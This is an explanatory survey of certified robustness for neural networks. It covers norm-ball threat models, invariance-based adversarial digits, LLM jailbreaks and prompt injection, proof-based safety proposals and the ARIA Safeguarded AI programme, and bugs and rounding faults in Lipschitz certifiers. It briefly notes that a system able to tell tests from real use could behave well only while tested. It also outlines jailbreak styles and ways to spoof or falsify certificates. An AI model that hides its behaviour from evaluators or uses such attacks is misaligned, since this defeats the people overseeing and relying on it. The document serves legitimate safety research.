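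An attacker may not need to alter a picture at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the network gets one wrong. If a defence lowers plain accuracy from 95% to 80%, this takes five tries on average instead of twenty. Many of the defences they reviewed did lower plain accuracy, which made them weaker against this attacker than an undefended network. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented in a separate subsection, arguing that the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He argued that designers should weigh plain accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attackers. In one comparison, which used a ten-step attack, a defence was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

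### Too weak and too strong

Mangal and colleagues summarise the criticism that the threat model is both too weak, because real attackers do not stay inside the ball, and too strong, because it gives them control of every pixel. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign changes a small part of the scene a great deal, and a camera records it from an angle and distance the attacker did not choose. An attacker limited to the norm ball can instead change every pixel of the recorded image, but only slightly.

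A certificate against an attacker who controls every pixel also covers one who controls only a few, provided that the total change stays within the radius. This extra strength reduces accuracy, because the network has to resist combinations of pixel changes that no physical attacker could produce. It is a more serious problem that the certificate gives no protection against the sticker.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a February 2025 meeting at the University of Pennsylvania of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others working on AI safety. It criticises many robustness methods for assuming "narrow and artificial" threat models. For example, it notes that attacks on vision systems usually obey a norm limit, while practical disturbances come from rain, fog or changes people make to the scene. Some of this criticism came from inside the field, as Corina Păsăreanu,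 one of the four discussion leads, had co-written the defence of certification by Mangal and colleagues. The report also lists local robustness among the properties that verification tools can check, and raises the concern that overestimating the worst case could make systems overly cautious and possibly less safe.

### How small the ball is

The usual ℓ2 radius for 1-Lipschitz networks, 36/255, is a length of 36 grey levels. If an attacker changes each of d values by the same amount a, the length of the change is a·√d, so the largest even change is

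a = 36 / √d.

An ℓ2 budget of 36 grey levels, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), changes each value by about 0.65 of a level. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 × 224 has 150,528 values, so each changes by about 0.09. Image files store whole grey levels, so an attacker who wants to alter as many values as possible has to change some by one level and leave the rest alone. The budget allows 36², or 1,296, such changes, which is 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 picture and less than 1% of those in an ImageNet picture.

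Other benchmarks allow larger changes. The common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value move by 8 levels at once, which on CIFAR-10 gives an ℓ2 length of about 443 levels, twelve times the ℓ2 limit. Even the ℓ2 radius of 1.9 that randomized smoothing can reach with σ = 0.5 is only about 1.2 levels per value when spread over an ImageNet picture. That radius covers repainting one pixel from black to white, a change of length 1.73, but not two, which takes 2.45.

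A sticker that covers 1% of an ImageNet picture and changes each value under it by half its range moves the picture an L2 distance of about 19, roughly 135 times the 36/255 radius. Harmless changes can also fall far outside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one in any norm. If the shift turns even one value from black to white, the distance is at least 1.0, about seven times the radius.

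Defenders can answer that the requirement is reasonable because the ball is so small. A change of a tenth of a grey level should not change a network's label from "dog" to "truck", so a network that fails at this radius is clearly at fault. The obvious way to make certificates more useful is to enlarge the ball, but a larger ball may contain pictures that people would label differently.

### When the ball contains a different digit

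An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer while the true label stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the reverse, called an invariance-based adversarial example, in which a small change alters the label people would give but the network keeps its old answer. If such a picture lies inside a certified ball, the certificate proves that the network gets it wrong.

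The experiment used MNIST because it was the only vision task on which networks had become robust in balls of substantial size. For each of 100 randomly chosen test digits, a program slightly shifted and rotated training digits with other labels to find the closest match, then used that match to alter the test digit within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

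Everybody gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the program changed people's label for 21% of its digits, and hand editing did so for 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures rose to 37% and 88%. Another version of the attack limited the number of altered pixels rather than the size of the change, and it changed people's label for 55% of the program's digits. Those digits had on average 26 altered pixels out of 784.

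Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified network that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. Its certificates proved that at least 87% of the MNIST test digits would keep their correct label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about chance for ten digits. The proof was mathematically correct, but the property it established, keeping the original label, was the wrong one for digits that people now labeled differently.

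The data is part of the reason. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. With a limit of 0.4, an attacker can fade ink from 1 to 0.6 and raise the background from 0 to 0.4. A network that treats everything above 0.5 as ink still recovers the original drawing, but people see the new strokes and may read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues mention a similar feature, the number of pixels above 0.5, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST. Changes of up to 0.4 don't affect it, although it presumably has little to do with what makes an 8. Because the test digits are as clean as the training digits, relying on such features does not lower the ordinary test score.

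Robust training made this problem worse. With the 0.3 limit, Tramèr and colleagues looked at the digits for which people had changed their answer. An undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and one adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Also shifting and rotating the training digits improved agreement, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

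The accuracy guarantee of Mangal and colleagues holds only if no change of size ε alters the true label, and these results undermine that assumption. They justify it by the separation between classes in standard datasets, but that separation is between natural pictures, and an attacker can also use the unnatural pictures between them. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Two balls of that radius don't overlap if their centres are more than 0.196 apart, and Yang and colleagues measured 0.212 between the closest training pictures with different labels. So CIFAR-10 is separated at this radius by that measure, yet people's labels change inside the balls.

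The defenders' best reply is that nobody certifies natural images at radii that large. The common ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is about a third of 25/255, and 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm is even smaller. Mangal and colleagues agree that a network should not keep its answer when a change alters the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues themselves said that the trade-off was not yet visible on harder tasks because nobody could train sufficiently robust networks for them. For natural images, then, the objection is a warning about what would happen at larger radii.

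### Why every radius errs in both directions

Tramèr and colleagues give an argument that doesn't depend on MNIST. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to picture x that makes people label it differently. Suppose that x shows a three and that the nearest picture of another digit, at distance ε*(x), shows a five. Unless the norm matches human judgement perfectly, some picture further away than the five still shows a three. If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the ball leaves out the distant three, and the network may misread it. If the radius is larger, the ball includes the five, and a certificate proves that the network labels the five as a three. Choosing a separate radius for each picture would keep the five out, but the ball would still leave out the distant three.

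In one example, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. Any ℓ2 ball centered on the photograph that includes the noisy image therefore also includes the pineapple.

On MNIST, a norm ball of radius 0.3 is both too small and too large. Adversarial training at that radius gave no protection against Gilmer and colleagues' background changes, which left the digit readable. The ball also contained altered digits that people read as something else.

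Constructing a measure of distance that agrees with people is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Such a measure would have to put every picture with the same label as x closer to x than any picture with a different label. Anybody who had it could classify pictures perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving every new picture the label of the nearest example. Mangal and colleagues also hold that similarity of meaning has no formal specification, but take this as a reason to certify norm balls. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that pursuing norm-ball robustness "may be inherently futile" for making models robust to arbitrary adversarial examples.

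The two conclusions are compatible if norm balls are only a partial goal. The argument shows that no radius gives full robustness, but a small ball may still give some. The argument is strongest against treating a larger certified radius as progress in itself, because beyond some point a larger radius means more certified mistakes.

### Language models and the missing original

An image classifier's correct answer depends on its input. If somebody replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should answer "dog". Researchers therefore need a way to specify which altered pictures still show a cat, and the norm ball does this crudely. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks don't require this kind of comparison, because developers want a model never to produce certain harmful content, whatever the prompt. An attacker succeeds with any prompt that elicits such content and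 has no reason to stay close to an original.

The attacks they list include role play, conversations that lead the model on over several turns, very long prompts and strings of gibberish. Some attackers change the model itself, by training it further on their own examples or by removing parts of it. Research on image classifiers would exclude these changes, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate. Researchers can define a ball around a prompt, for instance by allowing synonyms for each word, but a proof that the model refuses every version in that ball does not cover other ways of making the same request.

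Rando and colleagues disagree with some researchers who argue that the task is easier without a norm ball, because a behaviour that is always wrong needs no judgement about context. An attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are individually harmless. And a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text makes it produce that text without revealing any new weakness. Even a rule that the model must never do something therefore needs a definition of what counts as a violation, and developers usually leave that decision to another language model, which attackers may also be able to fool.

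Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads while working, removes one of these difficulties. The attacker's goal is often precise, such as making the model send an email, so researchers can check directly whether the attack succeeded. But the set of possible attacks is still unbounded, because the instructions can appear in almost any text the attacker controls.

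Rando and colleagues describe robustness inside the norm ball as necessary but not sufficient, and say that the shared limit let researchers compare methods. They do not conclude that norm balls were a mistake. They suggest setting similar problems for language models, such as jailbreaks that may only add a prefix of fixed length or make a limited number of changes to a sentence. The field has mostly avoided such artificial limits in favour of realistic attackers. The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They still recommend narrow, formal problems for work that aims at understanding, and they doubt that anybody who fails on those will solve the broader ones.

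In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues offered researchers a similar choice. They could model a realistic attacker, or they could stop claiming to improve security and present work on small input changes as a contribution to machine learning. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give one reason for such work in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. An adversary can often reduce a machine to random guessing even where it is more accurate than people, so robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy misses. Certificates can help measure that progress, but only at radii where people's own answers stay the same.

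## The dispute over formal guarantees for advanced AI

If norm-ball robustness is the wrong property to certify, researchers could look for a better one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers equip advanced AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, much as regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Two of its seventeen authors, Christian Szegedy and Clark Barrett, did early work on adversarial examples and neural network verification, respectively.

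Dalrymple and colleagues' argument against relying on tests resembles the history of broken image defences. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. Test results also depend on the conditions of the test. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in probably fails less than once per million miles, but that rate may rise if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. And a system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that dangerous systems need a guarantee that starts from an explicit model of the world.

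### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI, or its output, meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would relate molecular structures to disease, the specification would rule out sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and an AI would have to verify that the risk from each ordered sequence is below a conservative limit.

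Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, we can verify only relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, while harm usually depends on outcomes. A norm-ball certificate proves one such relation, that every picture in the ball gets the same label. Researchers can prove this because the ball and the label are fully defined, so nobody has to describe a road or a person. For the same reason, the certificate provides little information about harm. Whether a misread stop sign injures somebody depends on the traffic, the brakes and the car's other sensors, which the proof doesn't cover.

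Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would give if it worked. On their verifier scale, a norm-ball certificate belongs at level 9 of 10, which covers formal proofs and other sound limits on the probability of failure. Its specification fits level 3 of 7, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. Certification research has therefore made more progress on verification than on choosing specifications.

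A guarantee that uses a world model is only as good as the model. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step. If a proof shows that a system is safe in the model for n steps, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. A 99% guarantee over the same period needs a q of about 0.00001, and the evidence for that figure has to come from outside the proof. A norm-ball certificate avoids this calculation because it makes no predictions about the world. However, it still assumes that the attacker stays inside the ball, and it gives no probability that this is true.

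People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest describing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Norm-ball certification handles attackers in the same way. In both cases, the set is hard to choose. A set that is too small leaves out things people do, and one that is too large may leave the verifier unable to approve any useful action.

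### Checking outputs instead of networks

The framework allows the AI to remain a black box. Nothing it produces takes effect until the verifier has approved it, so the proof can be about a particular program or plan rather than the network that proposed it. An adversarial prompt might make the network suggest a dangerous plan, but a sound verifier with the right specification would reject it, so the network would not need to be certified.

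Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss an alternative to their approach, which is to prove safety directly. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which try to work out what a network's internal calculations do, to extract an understandable policy and then prove things about that policy. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that this is often harder than their approach, because it may be easier to write down how the world works than to understand a system that acts skilfully in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a method for playing chess well. They say that which approach is harder is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ between domains.

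A formal proof can still depend on neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues allow logical specifications in which networks define the concepts that nobody can write down, such as "harm". An AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may then find a harmful plan that the network labels harmless, which is an adversarial example against the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. Robustness research is relevant to this problem, but a norm-ball certificate would give little protection, because the AI has no reason to keep its plan close to one that people have already judged.

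### Replacing networks with verified software

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and would mostly stop running neural networks in powerful deployed systems. They want such systems to consist of proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Computer chips would run only programs with such a proof. They would start with the most dangerous targets, such as nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the chips that run advanced AI.

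Under this arrangement, people trust the program that checks the proof rather than the AI that wrote it. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot prove something false. The checker can be very small, and one for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but splitting the proof into parts makes the search easier. A proof of 40 binary symbols has about a trillion candidates, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols each have about two million in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become good at this kind of search.

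They also argue that only proof can be enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This argument is correct for a formal description of a machine, but even when the property holds, finding the proof may be infeasible, as the amount of computation needed for exact network verification shows.

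Tegmark and Omohundro write that proof-carrying programs "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They propose using networks to discover algorithms, which AI would then turn into ordinary code, either by writing it directly or by extracting it from a trained network. They expect no loss of performance, because they think networks are better than other programs at learning but not at running what they have learned. If this worked, certifying networks would matter very little for advanced AI.

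### How much of the world a proof can cover

Sceptics object that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, not to the system itself. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to look for errors in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This gave them assurance about the code, but it could not guarantee a safe landing or even rule out a faulty transistor in the onboard computer.

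Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety. Whether a new virus harms people depends on how their bodies respond, and biology is much harder to describe than a spacecraft. One of the most detailed simulations of a living cell, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium engineered to be simple, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

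The strength of this objection depends on what has to be proved about the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier, near-term goals. Such a machine can compare each order with a list and needs no model of the human body. Like a norm ball, a list is easy to check but doesn't cover dangers outside it. Proving a limit on the harm that any possible sequence could do is much more ambitious, and the sceptics are right that nobody has the science to do it.

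Omohundro has replied to the sceptics that physicists already know the laws governing everyday conditions, and that engineers have formal models and tested design rules for their own fields. This reply is weak in practice, because engineers usually rely on approximations that they check by experiment, and nobody can calculate the behaviour of a human body from particle physics. He also argues that designers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This argument is stronger, and certified training already takes this approach with neural networks.

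Designing a system so that its properties can be proved does not provide the specification, though. A programmer can specify that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. But to prove that a program will never damage any other program on the internet, the programmer would need a description of every other program, including its undiscovered faults. When critics pressed him, Omohundro described his aim as protecting infrastructure against AI attacks, through software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. That aim is much easier to specify than good behaviour by the AI, but it does not require certifying a neural network.

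Hatfield-Dodds's more general objection is that a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people worked out directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them more likely to be true. Hatfield-Dodds's objection does not apply to norm-ball certificates, which have no world model, but his alternative is close to what Gilmer and colleagues asked of researchers in that field.

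Another objection is that a buyer who has a proof about a machine must also know that their machine is the one the proof covers. A certificate for a network likewise covers one exact set of weights, and someone using a model over the internet cannot tell whether those weights produced the reply.

### Size, rounding and competition

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to verifying networks directly because he considers model weights intractable to reason about. Even a small language model, he argues, has a few billion parameters, far more than formal verification tools can usefully handle. This is true of exact methods. Interval bounds and randomized smoothing partly avoid this problem, but they have produced useful certificates mainly for much smaller networks.

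He adds that a proof is irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Researchers have found exploitable faults in a Lipschitz certifier, so the danger is real, but "irrelevant" is too strong because a careful certifier can leave a margin for rounding.

His last objection is about competition. He welcomes verified software wherever it works better but does not expect it to beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. Developers would therefore keep using networks for some tasks, and the risks from those networks would remain. He also does not think people can stay safe by building tools but not agents. A user could ask a tool for the best next action, send the answer to a robot, and repeat the process, which turns the tool into an agent.

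Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect AI to write a great deal of code, but the systems that write it are still neural networks. The evidence so far favours Hatfield-Dodds on whether software will replace networks. If networks remain in use, there is still a reason to certify them, but a certifiable network that is much less accurate than its rivals would be no more commercially competitive than verified software.

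### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest practical test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. The programme started in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and is due to end in late 2027. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan was to use frontier AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

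ARIA has since changed direction. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had ended a competition for teams to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway, and he would probably have selected none of the applicants. Nora Ammann later succeeded him as director, and he became a technical adviser. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

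ARIA also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems under software control, explaining that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This is a serious problem for the gatekeeper idea, even if every proof is correct, because a verifier protects people only from systems whose outputs have to pass through it. Anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without the verifier.

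The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme as evidence that this can work. Its formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand takes too much labour for large systems, and she hopes AI will change that. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she expects that people will still have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so her programme also funds ways for people to check those.

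Networks still have a place in the programme, as parts of larger systems. Suppose that a neural network controls a power grid, and write f(x) for the state that follows state x. Engineers can show that the grid settles down by finding a function V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always falls:

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every other state x in the region of interest.

If a simple controller halves the distance x to the target at each step, V(x) = x² works because its value falls to a quarter each time. Nobody can write V down for a complicated controller, so researchers train a second network to serve as V and then check the condition. Ammann expects the check to take far less work than the search. Like a norm-ball certificate, the condition is a claim about a network's output for every input in a set, and her list of acceptable evidence includes branch and bound, which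 network verifiers also use. But here the inputs are physical states and f comes from a world model, so the proof bears on whether the grid stays stable. This is the clearest use for network certification in the programme, but it applies to controllers, not to the frontier models that write the code and proofs.

Frontier developers have not adopted proof as their standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk based on evidence. The paper proposes alignment training, containment and monitoring as safeguards, not proofs about the network.

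## What a certificate gives a deployed system

Under ARIA's gatekeeper plan, a verifier would check each output of an AI system before it took effect. A norm-ball certificate can be used to check inputs in a similar way. A classifier receives a picture, predicts a label, runs a certifier at some radius ε, and returns the label only if the certifier succeeds. Mangal and colleagues call this inference-time certification and prove that an input that passes is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite result, that a certificate provides no information about whether somebody has attacked the input.

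### Two theorems about the same check

The proof by Mangal and colleagues is short. Let x be the input that the classifier receives and x₀ the original that the attacker started from. If x has a certificate, every input within ε of x gets the label F(x). The attacker can change an input by at most ε, so x₀ is one of those inputs, and

F(x₀) = F(x).

The attacker has therefore not changed the answer, provided the alteration stays within ε. This compares the network's answer with its own answer to the original picture, not with the true label. If the network would have labelled the original picture of a cat "dog", a certified "dog" for the altered picture does not count as an adversarial example.

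Cullen and colleagues consider an operator who has only the input and its certificate. The certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. If the picture is unaltered and correctly labeled, that nearest input might be an adversarial example. But if an attacker has already altered the picture so that the network mislabels it, the nearest input may be one that the network labels correctly. The operator sees a valid certificate in both cases.

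Suppose the system certifies at ε = 0.14, about the usual 36/255, and a picture of a cat is 0.2 from a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog". The picture has a certificate because 0.2 is more than 0.14. An attacker moves it by 0.5 straight across the boundary, to a point 0.3 inside the "dog" region. That point also has a certificate, so the system returns "dog". Both certificates are true, and the result is consistent with the theorem of Mangal and colleagues because the attacker moved the picture by more than 0.14. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture is about 2.3 grey levels out of 255 per value, which most people would not notice.

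The theorems are therefore compatible. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction will not change if the attacker is known to stay within ε. The disagreement is about what an operator can know. Nothing in a deployed classifier forces an attacker to stay within ε, and the certificate cannot provide evidence that they will. Cullen and colleagues are right about this, and few operators of real systems could get that evidence elsewhere.

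The limit also has to be in the right norm. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate in one norm may cover only a much smaller radius in another. For an input with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. At r = 0.14 on CIFAR-10, that bound is a small fraction of the change the usual ℓ∞ tests allow.

The check does force an attacker to make larger changes. If two certified inputs with different labels were at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels, which is impossible. An attacker who starts from a certified picture and wants a certified wrong answer must therefore change the picture by more than 2ε, or 0.28 in the example. If the original picture had no certificate, the attacker must still change it by more than ε, or 0.14.

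Attackers can also search for altered inputs that get the wrong label by a wide margin and so receive a large certificate, which researchers call a spoofed certificate. Cullen and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certificates, because they are usually close to a boundary, so an operator could use the radius to rank inputs by risk. They call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing, and an attacker who knows about the ranking can move the input further past the boundary. Publishing the radii may also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack guided by certificates that found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

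### When the certificate is false

Both theorems assume that the certifier is sound, but the Lipschitz certifier by Leino and others was not. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, describes its faults and presents a replacement written in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check proofs about the code.

Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier on MNIST, without any robust training, and it reached 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. A ReLU's output scales with its input, so these changes cancel, and the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. But the earlier certifier calculated a far smaller constant. It reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, about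 five times the usual radius for MNIST. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images, out of 10,000 in the test set.

The fault was in a standard method called power iteration. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Power iteration starts with a random vector v, multiplies it repeatedly by WᵀW, which turns it towards the direction of greatest stretch, and then measures

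‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖.

The program divides v by its length after each step to keep the numbers manageable. Leino and others added 0.000000001 to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights are tiny, this added number is larger than the length, so v shrinks at every step and the estimate comes out too low.

Power iteration is unsafe even without this bug. The ratio for any particular v cannot exceed the largest possible ratio, so the estimate approaches the true constant from below. If W stretches one direction by 1 and another by 0.9, and v starts halfway between them, the first estimate is 0.951 and the estimate after five steps is 0.990. The certifier divides by this constant, so underestimating it makes the radius too large. If each of ten layers has the five-step error, the radius is about 11% too large.

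Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, whose greatest stretch is the square of W's, and repeats this n times. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the greatest stretch, and takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the result to undo the repeated squaring. For the same W, the estimate starts at 1.345 and falls to 1.00002 after five steps. Stopping early makes the certificate smaller than it could be, but it is still true. Brau and colleagues also recommend switching to Gram iteration for anyone who uses power iteration for certificates.

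Another bug affected the inputs rather than the weights. The earlier certifier approved any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although such an input is exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knew the weights could search for an input with all scores at zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

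Their own certifier avoids these faults and calculates in exact fractions, but its proof is about a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and real networks round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the certifier's conservatism was not enough to absorb the rounding. For networks in float32, a standard 32-bit number format, he found certified inputs for which the network labelled another input inside the radius differently, though only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, he searched around the certified test pictures for ordinary image files that would refute a certificate and found none.

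Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and had the next layer subtract it. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but float32 stores numbers near a million in steps of 1/16, so rounding removes much of the detail in the original values before the subtraction. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another picture within the radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks gave 204 and 370 false certificates. His search could miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

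Murray then built a certifier that subtracts a worst-case allowance for rounding from the margin. It rejected all the false certificates he had found. On ordinary networks, the allowance lowered the certified share only from 95.7% to 95.5% for MNIST, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding with a more precise run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%.

In float16, a 16-bit format, his certifier approved nothing. The worst-case rounding error in a sum of n terms grows roughly as n · u, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. In float16, u is about 0.0005, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so n · u is about 1.5 in the first layer. The possible error is then larger than the quantities the network is adding. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but a sound proof has to allow for the worst case.

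This is a problem for large models, which developers often run at 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, a 2026 family of 1-Lipschitz networks with up to billions of parameters, because its training uses reduced precision to make the Lipschitz constraint practical to enforce. Murray suggests modelling chips that multiply in 16 bits but add the results in 32, which might make certificates possible on that hardware.

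No certifier described here is proved correct at every step from the mathematics to the prediction. Tobler and colleagues proved their code correct but assumed that the network computes exactly. Murray allowed for rounding in the network and checked his theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier he ran is a separate, unverified Python program. He developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would take over much of the work of writing proofs. He still had to check himself that the definitions and theorem statements matched the intended mathematics.

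### The price of refusing to answer

A system that returns only certified answers refuses some inputs that nobody has attacked. The table gives results for the three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained for robustness, with the rounding-safe figures from Murray's certifier.

| Test pictures | ε | Accuracy on all pictures | Share certified | Accuracy on certified pictures | Share certified, allowing for float32 rounding |
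|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.7% | 95.1% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.1% | 77.9% | 18.9% |

Refusing 4% of handwritten digits may be acceptable, but the CIFAR-10 classifier would refuse more than half of its pictures. That classifier is a small network with a simple design. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% certified robust accuracy for the best CIFAR-10 networks at this radius, so those networks would refuse at most 22%.

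Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator gets. Mangal and colleagues say that a failed check comes with no guarantee. The CIFAR-10 figures support Mangal and colleagues' view, at least for detecting attacks, because most untouched pictures fail the check. Many of the failures do reflect real fragility, since Murray's attacks succeeded on at least 33.4% of the test pictures, and no sound certifier could have approved those. Another 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

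An attacker can also cause refusals. In the earlier example, the original cat picture was 0.2 from the boundary. A change of 0.07, well within the 0.14 limit that the certificate assumes, can move it to 0.13, which is too close to certify, so the system refuses to answer. The system is guaranteed to answer after any change of size ε only if the original picture has a certificate at 2ε. Randomized smoothing has a similar weakness.

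The other theorem of Mangal and colleagues, on accuracy under attack, does not solve this problem. It assumes that moving a natural input by at most ε does not change its true label. If the input has a certificate, the move does not change the network's label either, so certified inputs that were classified correctly stay correct. But the theorem covers a classifier that always answers. If the system refuses uncertified inputs, an attacker can turn some of those correct answers into refusals. An attacker might want a content filter to refuse a picture, depending on what the system does with refused pictures.

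Mangal and colleagues suggest that a system could reject uncertified inputs or send them to a person. Neither option helps a vehicle that must decide within a fraction of a second, so it needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down.

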